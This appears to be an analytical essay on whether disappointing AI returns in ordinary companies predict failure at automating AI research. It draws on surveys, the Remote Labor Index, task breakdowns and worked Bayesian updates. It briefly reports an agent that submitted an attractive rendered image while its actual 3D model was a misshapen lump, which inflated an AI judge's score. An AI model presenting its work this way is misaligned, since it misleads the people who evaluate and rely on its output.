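# Whether failures of AI in the broad economy predict failures at automating AI research

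## The question and the terms it needs

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of making better AI systems: choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than a human would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, now use their own models in their research every day. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers at these companies often start using a new model before the public can, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the record of an expert workshop held in July 2025.

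AI has a less impressive record outside the laboratories. Many ordinary companies have put it to work, which is called enterprise deployment, and many report small returns. Toner and colleagues call the evidence on productivity across the economy mixed. This record might seem to predict that AI will also struggle to automate AI research. The reasoning is that if AI cannot be trusted with a furniture maker's accounts, it is unlikely to take over from the people who design AI.

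Written out, the inference has three steps:

1. AI systems disappoint in ordinary companies.
2. The causes of that disappointment are also at work in AI research.
3. So AI systems will disappoint at automating AI research.

Whether AI's failures in the broad economy predict failures at automating AI research depends largely on whether the causes of those failures are also present in AI research. People who find the conclusion obvious tend to leave this step unstated. Suppose a delivery van was late all last month. If its engine overheats, it will be late on any route, but if a low bridge forces it into a detour, it will be late only on routes with that bridge. You can't predict much about a new route from the van's record until you know the cause.

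Some causes of disappointment with AI in companies lie in the model, which makes mistakes, loses track of long tasks, and does not get better at a job by doing it. Others lie in the company, where records are split among old programs that cannot share data, staff have not been trained, and the legal department has not yet given its approval. Only the model's faults, such as making up figures, carry over when a different employer uses it.

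The division between faults of the model and features of its setting is a little too neat, because some failures depend on both. Unreliable output is a fault of the model, but the harm it does depends on who catches the error and how soon. The same weakness can therefore persist in AI research and do much less damage there. Finding out whether the damage is smaller requires examining the research work itself.

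The inference can also be bad even if its conclusion is true, because AI research may stall for reasons of its own. Toner and colleagues list a shortage of computing power as one possible reason, and that shortage doesn't keep a furniture maker from automating its bookkeeping. Someone can therefore reject the inference without expecting fast progress.

### What researchers do, and three meanings of automating it

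Following a small interview study, Toner and colleagues divide AI research into six kinds of work. Research scientists mostly come up with hypotheses and design experiments, research engineers mostly run the experiments and analyse the results, and both read other people's work and communicate their own. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers, who said that planning and coming up with ideas were vital but took less time than coding and debugging. They disagreed about how much of this work an agent could do for them. Owen asked them about one well-specified task, which was to replace a component of an existing model with a more efficient variant, retrain the model and measure the result. One participant thought that a system able to do such work would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save hours or days in a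 project of several months. The interviews date from August 2024, when people still wrote most of the code themselves, so the proportions have probably shifted.

"Automating" AI research can mean three different things. AI may assist researchers, who still do the job but work faster with a model that drafts functions and explains error messages. AI may do most of the research tasks, while people decide what to work on, check the results and approve anything expensive. Or AI may do research with no humans, from choosing the question to deciding whether to release the finished model. This last outcome is often called recursive self-improvement.

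Confusing the three makes the same facts look either trivial or alarming. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-level scale, from no AI involvement at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 3, "AI collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, while humans make the decisions and combine the pieces. Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its research work has reached at least that level, but says that its model Claude "leads" only 26%, and people there still set the overall direction. Pistillo and colleagues count the handover as complete only when AI has both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions. If a laboratory had a fully capable system but kept a person in charge, the handover would still be incomplete.

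AI can also speed up research substantially while people are still doing some of it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, objected in May that a risk report by Anthropic had overlooked this possibility. By the autumn, METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's conclusions at length. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with a good deal of uncertainty, but its sources inside the company said AI mainly assisted researchers rather than working autonomously. Anthropic's own threshold is for AI-assisted research to double the pace of progress, which could happen with humans in charge throughout. Anthropic has since declared that it meets this threshold,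 although *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it based this on the models it expects rather than the ones it has.

Even a very good argument that AI cannot do research alone doesn't settle how fast progress will go. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which humans keep control of direction and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

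*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes software that logs how researchers spend their hours, which would help identify when a laboratory moves from assistance to delegation. If researchers spent less time on research itself and more on instructing AI and checking its output, that would be strong evidence of automation. But the log would not show whether the tasks people still do are the ones delaying all the others.

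### An invoice and a training run

Two invented examples illustrate the comparison between company and laboratory. Both involve an agent, an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A model on its own only produces output. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called a scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions.

One agent works in the furniture maker's accounts department. Suppliers e-mail their invoices. The agent opens each invoice, looks for the matching purchase order and delivery note, books the cost to an account and queues the payment.

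The other agent works at a frontier laboratory on a training run, the computation in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. The agent gets the code for a small run and instructions to reach the same quality of prediction in less time. It edits the code, starts the run, and checks the time and quality. If the run was faster and the quality held, it keeps the change. Then it tries another change. This task is verifiable, meaning that a computer can score the result automatically and with few resources.

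| | Supplier invoices | Faster training run |
|---|---|---|
| How fast and how clearly a score arrives | Late and incomplete: a wrong booking may surface at the yearly audit, or never | In minutes or hours, as two numbers |
| What an error costs | Money goes to the wrong account, or a supplier stops delivering | Some computing time; the agent drops the change |
| How much of the needed knowledge is in writing | Orders and invoices are on file; the reason this supplier may add a freight charge is in a clerk's head | Most of it: code, logs and the results of earlier runs |
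| Who supervises | A clerk who knows invoices well and AI models hardly at all | A researcher who builds AI models for a living |
| Who must give permission | The head of finance, IT security, perhaps the auditor | The researcher, within a fixed budget of computing time |

No row of the table describes a property of the model. The same model could run both agents in different scaffolds. If it did well on the training run and badly on the invoices, the model alone could not explain the difference, so we would look for the explanation in these five rows. If it failed at both in the same way, it would be much less convincing to blame the company.

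The training run makes AI research look easier to automate than it often is. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent to implement a method from a paper, test it and report back. If the agent reports failure, either the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake, and comparing two numbers won't show which. Someone has to check the result by hand, roughly as with the accounts clerk. Scale also causes trouble. Another interviewee pointed to training methods that had never worked on small models but do work on very large ones, so a quick score on a small run can mislead. Testing at full size is slow and expensive, and one researcher can no longer approve it alone. Pistillo and colleagues count a costly training run among the decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, and senior staff still make such decisions. For a run of that size, the rows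 on errors and permission look much more like the furniture maker's.

A computer can check some of the work on invoices, such as whether the total matches the purchase order. The two examples are towards opposite ends of a range, and both kinds of workplace also have tasks in the middle.

### The two positions, and what depends on them

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) concludes that automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. On this sceptical view, a researcher's job looks easy to automate only if one considers the coding and ignores the rest. The weaknesses that limit AI in an office, such as trouble with long and messy tasks, also limit it in research. Sceptics argue that a system able to replace researchers could also run an accounts department, so the fact that AI does not yet do so is fair evidence that no such system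 exists.

Optimists think AI research is unusually well suited to automation by AI, because much of the work can be scored and nearly all of it leaves digital records. Toner and colleagues add that laboratory staff know which tasks suit their models, and that they naturally develop and test new models on their own tasks, which they know best. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, argues that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, would take a person only a few hours, and that current systems can already handle jobs of that length. An optimist can therefore accept every disappointing report from the furniture maker and still deny that it has much to do with the laboratory.

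Outsiders mostly can't observe research automation inside AI laboratories directly. Toner and colleagues found that public knowledge of it depends almost entirely on what the companies choose to release, which is patchy. Even an invited inspection has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Returns from AI in the wider economy are much easier to observe, since companies answer surveys and publish accounts. That makes them an attractive substitute for direct evidence, and a reasonable one if the sceptics are right that AI good enough to transform research should show up in ordinary offices at around the same time.

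If AI research is an exception, weak returns in the economy give little warning of rapid AI progress. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research speeds up enormously in secret inside AI companies, and the outside world notices little until the resulting systems begin to operate there. They also think a laboratory could conceivably automate its research completely and still lack the data to make its systems useful in other industries. Ordinary companies would then keep reporting disappointing results for some time, and a government that waited for productivity statistics to improve before preparing would start late.

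## What goes wrong when companies deploy AI, and why

The most useful recent evidence on what ordinary companies get from AI comes from two large consultancy surveys and the published accounts of big American companies. All of it looks discouraging, but it is vaguer than the headlines about it.

### What the surveys and the accounts show

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which 1,719 people answered in May and June. Among organisations with yearly revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents, meaning that they had got past trials in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. In the same survey, 37% said AI had added some amount to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as in 2025.

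A yes-or-no question can hide progress, because a company whose gain from AI grew from 1% of earnings to 4% answers yes both times. But Tinkoff and colleagues also counted the respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of earnings and call its effect significant. That share didn't change either, and is only about 6%.

Meanwhile 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Both answers can be honest. If a clerk finishes the invoices early and spends the rest of the afternoon on other things, the company pays the same wages. Its earnings rise only if it sells more or spends less. Just 14% of respondents said AI had helped to shrink their workforce over the past year, although 32% had expected that the year before. People may also overrate their own speed, as some studies of software developers have found. Nearly three quarters of the respondents who described their own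 use of AI were executives or senior managers.

*Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why*, by the consultancy Bain & Company, covers AI savings at 951 companies, each with revenue above $100 million, according to The Star's *AI savings misses should make executives uncomfortable* (2026). The most common target, which 37% of the companies had set, was to cut costs by 11% to 20%. Of the companies that measured the outcome, nearly 40% had saved 10% or less. The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* reports that 43% saved more than 10%, and that 14% saved more than 21%.

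Bain's two main figures describe different groups of companies. A company that aimed for savings of 5% and achieved them counts among the nearly 40%, even though it met its target. Bain is writing about automation in general, which includes "robotic process automation", software that follows fixed rules to do things like copy numbers from one program to another. Bain reports that savings fell short in each wave, from this kind of software to generative AI. Software that follows fixed rules doesn't invent numbers, so if it also disappointed, something besides the faults peculiar to language models was holding those companies back.

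In October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made a stronger claim than either consultancy. He wrote in a note that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Apollo Says AI Has Shown 'Zero' Payoff Outside Tech*, 2026). He compared seven technology giants, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. InfoCom's *Apollo* (2026) reports that revenue per worker at the seven rose from about $550,000 in 2022 to nearly $800,000, while at the other companies it has stayed around $550,000 for seven years and profit margins are still roughly 10%.

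The rise at the giants is weak evidence about the benefits of using AI, because several of them sell it, or sell the chips and computing power behind it. The flat line at the other 493 is more relevant, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect. Suppose, for illustration, that all companies are the same size and that AI has raised earnings by 10% at McKinsey's top 6%, by 2% at the other 31% that see any effect, and not at all at the rest. Average earnings would then be about 1.2% higher. A profit margin of 10% would become 10.1%, too small a change to notice on a chart. Competition could hide even more, since a company that cuts its prices when its costs fall may end up with the same margin.

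Margins also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, notes that health care margins have halved since 2015. And many of the 493 companies may not use AI much. According to Realtid's *Toppekonomen*, a Swedish account of the October note, Slok relies on payment data showing that a small number of companies, mainly venture-backed technology firms, do most of the spending on AI. The margins of a company that barely uses AI don't show how well AI works. Slok's comparison does, however, rule out a large, widespread payoff by the autumn of 2026.

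People still cite an older and more famous figure, that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's NANDA project published in summer 2025. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. By their count, 60% of organisations had considered a task-specific AI tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% were using one successfully.

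The 95% includes every organisation that didn't report a success, and most of those never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that did, 5 in 20 succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots would be 75%. Success meant that the people using or running the tool thought it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The count excluded general chatbots, which far more organisations had adopted. The sample was also small and hand-picked, and most people who quote the 95% figure get its denominator wrong. The figure describes models that are now well over a year old.

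### Faults of the model and faults of the company

All these sources offer reasons for the disappointment, and most of the reasons are easy to picture in the furniture maker's accounts department.

Some of the problems lie in the model. The agent makes errors, so a clerk has to read what it has booked, which uses up some of the time it saved. It doesn't learn from feedback, so a clerk who corrects a freight charge on Monday finds the same mistake on Thursday. It also loses context, and by about the fortieth invoice it may stop following an instruction it got at the start. Slok added some subtler faults in October. According to InfoCom, he thinks business runs mainly on judgement, and that AI cannot grasp things like accountability, trust, company culture and unwritten rules.

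Deployments also fail for reasons within the company. The purchase orders may be in a program the agent can't open. In Bain's survey, 41% named data access and integration as a barrier, more than named any other. Sometimes nobody has decided what the agent is for, so nobody can tell whether it has helped. In 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of unclear business value, rising costs and weak risk controls, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*.

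Savings will also fall short if the business case assumed that the agent would work alone, because most companies in Bain's sample keep a human involved. At 38% a human has to approve what the agent does, and at another 32% a human steps in when the agent meets something it can't handle. Only 7% run fully autonomous agents. Finally, the company may leave the rest of the work as it was. An agent that books an invoice in a minute helps the furniture maker very little if payments still go out once a fortnight. Nearly three quarters of McKinsey's top 6% had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others.

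Controls belong on both lists, because the company makes the rule that a human must approve each payment, but does so partly because the agent gets payments wrong. In Bain's own success story, Amazon's finance department uses AI to summarise changes in the rules on value-added tax, which cut the work on each change from 26 minutes to 2. Experts accept 80% of the summaries as they are, but somebody still has to look at all of them because nobody knows in advance which 20% need changing. Unwritten rules are just as hard to classify, since the company never wrote them down and the model never learned them.

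The sources disagree about which kind of cause matters most:

| Source | Evidence | Main explanation | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The GenAI Divide*, 2025 | Interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey answers | Tools don't keep feedback or adapt to the job | Model |
| Bain & Company, 2026 | Survey of 951 companies | Data, governance and old processes | Company |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Survey of 1,719 people | Organisations can't absorb change fast enough | Company |
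| Slok, June 2026 | Profit margins | In regulated industries, process overhauls and privacy requirements | Company |
| Slok, October 2026 | Profit margins, revenue per worker | AI lacks business judgement | Model |

Slok appears twice because he stressed different causes within four months, based on much the same data. His June reasons come from The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take ...*. The two sets of reasons are compatible, and he may well believe both. But either set would produce flat margins, so he can't use the margins to choose between them.

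The surveys aren't much better at showing why deployments fail. Their findings match the work of the organisations that ran them, with consultancies that advise on reorganisation finding that companies need to reorganise, and a university project that develops infrastructure for AI agents finding that they need better agents. Both may be right, but executives who name a barrier are guessing what would have happened without it, and the questionnaire can easily influence their guess.

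One of Bain's results shows how misleading such lists can be. Poor access to data was named by 40% of the companies that missed their AI targets and 44% of those that hit them, the reverse of what you would expect if it made AI programmes fail. Bain suggests that the successful companies have more trouble with data because they use AI on a larger scale. That sounds plausible, but it means that the list reflects how far a company has got rather than why it failed. McKinsey's finding about redesigned workflows has a similar weakness. It rests on 92 high performers, and a company might just as well redesign its workflows because AI was already producing good results.

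Executive surveys cannot properly separate the causes, because that would require putting a better model into the same company, or the same model into a company with none of these obstacles.

### Freelance work without the company

The Remote Labor Index comes much closer. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, built from real freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the 240 completed projects came from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and included 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio, data analysis and web apps. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

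The agent gets the client's brief and all the files it needs. It doesn't have to request database access, wait for the legal department, or fit into an existing workflow. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

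When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, and the top score later rose to 4.2%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that built the index with Scale Labs, gives the latest scores, from July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 8.3% and 15.8%.

Fable 5's score is slightly uncertain because American export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元. The first published figure was 16.1%. Counting all the missing projects as failures lowers it to 14.6%, still well ahead of the rest.

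The models also had a better setup than their predecessors. Each had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. So part of the rise since October comes from the scaffold and the budget.

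Even so, the best agent failed at more than four projects in five, although no company's organisation could hinder it. This seems to me the best evidence that companies aren't the whole problem. Scale Labs also sorted the failures at launch. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality, some of them childlike, and 35.7% were incomplete, for instance because a video broke off early. Those agents were much weaker than today's, but reorganising the furniture maker would not fix an incomplete video.

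The index is less helpful for identifying which of the model's faults is to blame. Losing track of long tasks doesn't seem to be the main one, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took the freelancer longer. Models still can't do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, yet they can finish some coding in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center thinks agents are worst at operating graphical software, which a great many of the projects require. AI researchers rarely have to do tasks like swapping the stone in a 3D model of an engagement ring, so a low score on the index is weaker evidence against automating AI research than it would be if the projects consisted mainly of code and experiments.

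Grading the work was hard for AI too. The Center tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to agree with them about earlier models. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while the humans scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%, though it got the ranking mostly right. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a misshapen lump. A judge has to open the model to catch that. The faster training run from the previous section doesn't have this problem because its score consists of two numbers.

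The index is stricter than an ordinary workplace because it gives a zero to any deliverable that needs another hour of a professional's work, whereas a company would accept it and pay for the hour. But the index can also overstate what AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession. The makers also left out every project in which the freelancer had to deal directly with a client, although finding out what the client wants is most of the work in many office jobs.

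### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

People who blame the company often point to diffusion lag, the delay between when a technology becomes capable and when it is widely and effectively used. They argue that factories took decades to reorganize around the electric motor, and that offices will need time to reorganize around AI.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that companies hire people all the time without reorganizing around each one, and that a capable newcomer who knows nothing about the firm is soon doing useful work. An AI with the abilities of a human worker should fit in even faster, because it could read all of the company's messages and files within minutes. Hiring people is also risky because it's hard to tell who is good, but a company that had found one good AI worker could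 run more copies of it.

As an argument it has this form:

1. If AI systems could do what human office workers do, companies would put them to work quickly and on a huge scale.
2. Outside coding, companies haven't done so.
3. So AI systems can't yet do what human office workers do.

Patel thinks the main thing today's AI systems lack is the ability to learn on the job. He still expects human-like systems within a decade or two, and thinks people underestimate how much those systems will change the world.

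The conclusion is surely true, and the Remote Labor Index provides separate evidence for it. But one can dispute whether it means diffusion lag is an excuse.

In *Dwarkesh Patel is WRONG about the "Output Gap"*, the blogger daveshap objects that industry isn't waiting for a drop-in worker, an AI that could take over an employee's job without any changes to the job. If he is right, Patel has set the wrong test. Much useful technology, such as the electric motor, never resembled an employee, and companies still took years to benefit from it.

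Another reply is that companies give newcomers permissions that they don't give agents. A new accounts clerk has a login on the first day and is soon booking invoices alone. In a PYMNTS survey of executives, 89% already used agents somewhere in the business, but 78% would let them read company systems without changing anything, 18% would let them carry out tasks with a human's approval, and 2% would let them run routine work on their own. An agent with read-only access can't save a clerk much time, however capable it is.

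Patel could answer that executives would soon relax if agents stopped making mistakes. I think that's about half right. Reliability would help a great deal, but permission also depends on knowing who answers for a mistake. When a clerk pays the wrong supplier, the furniture maker knows whom to talk to. Bain & Company found that most organisations had no clear owner for the governance of agents. Hospitals and banks also have privacy rules that even a flawless agent would have to satisfy. So some delay would remain even if agents were capable enough, though it would probably be much shorter than the one we see now, which is a point in Patel's favour.

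The two explanations, that the model isn't good enough and that the company hasn't reorganised, can both be true of the same company. Present AI is far better than a clerk at some things and far worse at others, so it can't take over the clerk's whole job. The company has to split the job up, hand over the parts that suit the agent and build checks around them. That work is slow, and most of it would be unnecessary if the agent could do everything the clerk does, so in this case the missing capability causes the delay.

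The words "outside coding" in the second step matter most for the question about AI research, because Patel grants that AI already provides a good deal of value in coding, which is a large part of what AI researchers do. His argument shows that AI lacks something human office workers have, but we can't tell from how quickly furniture makers adopt AI whether research needs that thing to the same degree.

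### How far weak returns should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. To take account of new evidence, you multiply the odds by how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false:

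odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if true) ÷ P(evidence if false)

Suppose someone initially gives a 30% chance to the claim that AI will be doing most AI research within three years (the numbers here are illustrative, not estimates). The evidence they then consider is the weak returns from AI in ordinary companies. Suppose the chance of seeing weak returns today is 90% if the claim is false, since AI would then probably not be good enough to transform ordinary companies either.

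The conclusion then depends on how likely weak returns would be if AI research were about to be automated. If the causes lie mostly in the companies, with their closed databases and approval queues, weak returns would be nearly as likely in that case as otherwise, with a probability of perhaps 0.8. If the causes lie mostly in a limit of the models that would also hamper research, the probability would be lower, perhaps 0.3, because AI that was close to doing research should have got past that limit.

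| | Weak returns come mostly from companies | Weak returns come mostly from a limit that research shares |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of weak returns if the claim is true | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability of weak returns if the claim is false | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ratio | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Odds before | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Odds afterwards | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Probability afterwards | 28% | 12.5% |

The same disappointing surveys lower one person's estimate from 30% to 28% and another's from 30% to 12.5%. Both calculations are correct, but the two people disagree about why the furniture maker's agent failed. Someone who finds the two explanations equally likely, whether or not the claim is true, can use the average of 0.8 and 0.3, which is 0.55, and gets an estimate of about 21%.

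It's easy to update too far by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose the person who chose 0.3 multiplies it by a third three times, once each for McKinsey's survey, Bain's survey and Slok's charts. The forecast falls from 30% to under 2%. But the three sources measure largely the same thing, so the second and third add little once you know the first. A forecaster who already knew about weak returns before settling on 30% shouldn't multiply at all.

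Executives who report on the past year are also describing older models, which their companies chose, tested and approved some time before. Laboratory researchers, as the previous section noted, often use new models before the public can. The best score on the Remote Labor Index almost quadrupled between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. When models improve that fast, weak returns from last year's systems are fairly likely even if research is close to automation, which is a reason to raise the 0.3.

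Strong returns would be much more informative than weak ones. On the numbers above, they have a probability of only 0.1 if the claim is false. Someone who thinks companies and research share the same obstacle gives them a probability of 0.7 if the claim is true, so seeing them would raise that person's forecast from 30% to 75%. A sceptic who treats today's disappointing surveys as important evidence should therefore be ready to raise their forecast a lot if the next surveys are good.

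In the Remote Labor Index, agents failed at most of the projects even though no company was involved, so it is hard to defend the full 0.8 by blaming companies for every failure. Defending 0.3 requires showing that the models have serious faults and that the same faults would hinder research, which is rather different work from designing rings and booking invoices.

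## Whether a researcher's job needs the same abilities as other office work

One way to defend the lower number is to show that a researcher's job includes most of what other office jobs include. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies how fast AI is progressing and why. They are replying to the popular prediction that AI will automate science before everything else, which assumes that science is mostly abstract reasoning. Today's models are good at suggesting hypotheses, analysing data and writing code, so scientists would be among the first to lose their jobs if their work consisted only of those tasks.

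Erdil and Barnett think the job is much broader. A researcher also has to keep a project going for months, remember what happened in it, use many kinds of software and coordinate with other people. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will also be able to replace most other workers, including the furniture maker's accounts clerk.

In April 2025 Erdil applied the same thought to AI research, and so expected that automating it would not be much easier than automating remote work in general. His median estimate was that all remote work would be automated in about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He calls his arguments against runaway progress in AI software, including this one, "not very strong".

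For an AI that can replace a researcher to be able to replace a clerk too, research has to require everything that bookkeeping requires, to at least the same degree. It isn't enough that research requires a wide range of abilities. Surgery does too, but a machine that could replace surgeons might still be bad at selling houses. Suppose an AI bookkeeping agent fails because it keeps clicking on the wrong box in an old accounting program. A researcher who works by typing commands never opens such a program, so the failure gives us little reason to expect trouble with research. If the agent fails because by the afternoon it has forgotten what it agreed with a supplier in the morning, we should worry about research too.

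### Medical scientists as a stand-in

The main evidence is a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, with importance scores, from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations. Erdil and Barnett asked whether someone could do each task with abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities, including coding and writing reports. They answered yes for 6 of the 14 tasks, but for only one of the five most important.

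The table lists the eight tasks for which they answered no. The right-hand column adds the nearest equivalent of each task in AI research, though the choice of equivalent is a matter of judgement.

| Importance | Task of a medical scientist | Nearest equivalent in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Following safety procedures with toxic materials | None |
| 91 | Evaluating the effects of drugs, pesticides and microorganisms | Testing how a change in training affects a model |
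| 87 | Planning and directing studies of disease | Planning and directing experiments on models |
| 87 | Preparing and analysing tissue and cell samples | Preparing and inspecting data |
| 78 | Developing methods and instruments, analysing data, presenting findings | Much the same, with software as the instrument |
| 77 | Studying health and physiological processes | Studying how models work |
| 73 | Investigating the causes and spread of diseases | Finding out why a model fails |
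| 70 | Using equipment such as electron microscopes | Running jobs on a computing cluster |

AI research has no equivalent of the safety procedures, and several of the other tasks no longer require physical work. Instead of preparing cell samples at a laboratory bench, an AI researcher prepares datasets, mostly by writing code, which counts as abstract reasoning under Erdil and Barnett's definition. If testing a change and running jobs on a cluster also count as coding, abstract reasoning would be enough for 9 of the 13 remaining tasks, compared with 6 of 14 in medical science. So judging AI research by medical science probably makes it look harder to automate than it is.

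Excluding laboratory work weakens the argument but doesn't eliminate it, because the four remaining tasks all require someone to decide what to investigate or to interpret an unexpected result. Planning and directing studies also ranks near the top of the list for importance.

Relabeling tasks could also lower the count. Erdil and Barnett put conferring with health departments and advising doctors under abstract reasoning alone, although they count coordinating with other people among the harder parts of research. If those two tasks and teaching were relabeled, only 3 of the 14 tasks would remain under abstract reasoning alone. Since the count could reasonably be 3, 6 or 9, it can't support much of a conclusion by itself.

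Erdil and Barnett then used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into three groups: tasks that need only abstract reasoning, tasks that also need complex computer use, and tasks that require someone to be physically present. They conclude from the results that much of research involves physical work and "advanced agency", the ability to carry out long and complicated work independently. This evidence covers more occupations, but it consists of one model's labels for task descriptions and doesn't show what researchers do all day.

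The group that needs computer use is the most relevant to AI research. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites evidence that this horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter when the model has to work by looking at a screen and clicking. At 100 times shorter, a five-hour horizon becomes three minutes. This is a serious problem for an agent using an accounting program, but a much smaller one for an agent that trains models, because most of that work consists of code and typed commands.

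The computer-use part of the argument therefore applies poorly to AI research, and the physical part hardly at all. But AI research still requires planning, coordination and keeping track of a long project. The eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024, mostly about engineering, gave a similar list of what AI had to improve, which didn't include computer use or physical work. They listed reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty.

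### What AI already does, task by task

O\*NET isn't much help with AI research. Its closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of the 15 tasks listed there is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an engineer does. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore proposed a finer list in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It has over sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's short reference entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for example, includes watching training runs to catch problems as they emerge, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the finished model available to users.

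Denain, Kwon and Ho compiled the list of tasks from earlier literature and their own brainstorming, then rated from 0 to 5 how much they think current AI automates each one. Anthropic later adopted this scale. They call the ratings quite subjective and invite researchers to correct them. The list is still a big improvement on using medical scientists, because any disagreement is at least about the right job.

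The developers of an openly published model for mathematics and web search made a similar assessment of their own work, reported in *ZGCM-1* (2026). Nine of the main contributors each rated 11 kinds of task from level 1, where people direct everything and AI helps with single steps, to level 5, where AI also chooses the research objectives. The team then agreed on a level for each:

| Kind of task | Agreed level |
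|---|---|
| Experimentation and monitoring | 4 |
| Deployment engineering | 4 |
| Seven other kinds | 3 |
| Designing the model's architecture | 2 |
| Designing the learning algorithm | 2 |

At level 2, AI follows procedures that people have specified, and people handle the exceptions. None of the nine contributors rated either kind of design work above 3.

This is a small team judging its own work, and its levels aren't the same as Epoch's. Still, the ratings aren't quite what the argument from breadth would lead you to expect. Looking after experiments seems to require keeping a project in mind for days, yet it gets one of the highest ratings. Perhaps that is because watching a run consists of many short checks, each of which makes sense without much memory of the others. Designing a new learning algorithm gets one of the lowest ratings, though it looks closer to pure abstract reasoning,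 which models are supposed to be best at.

Anthropic's figures cover a larger company but are less detailed. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, as of August, Claude was not fully autonomous in any research area Anthropic measured. In both assessments, people still have work to do, which in *ZGCM-1* is mostly deciding what to build.

### A researcher tries to hand over the job

In early 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to get AI to do three real tasks from the office. The researcher deliberately chose fairly difficult tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

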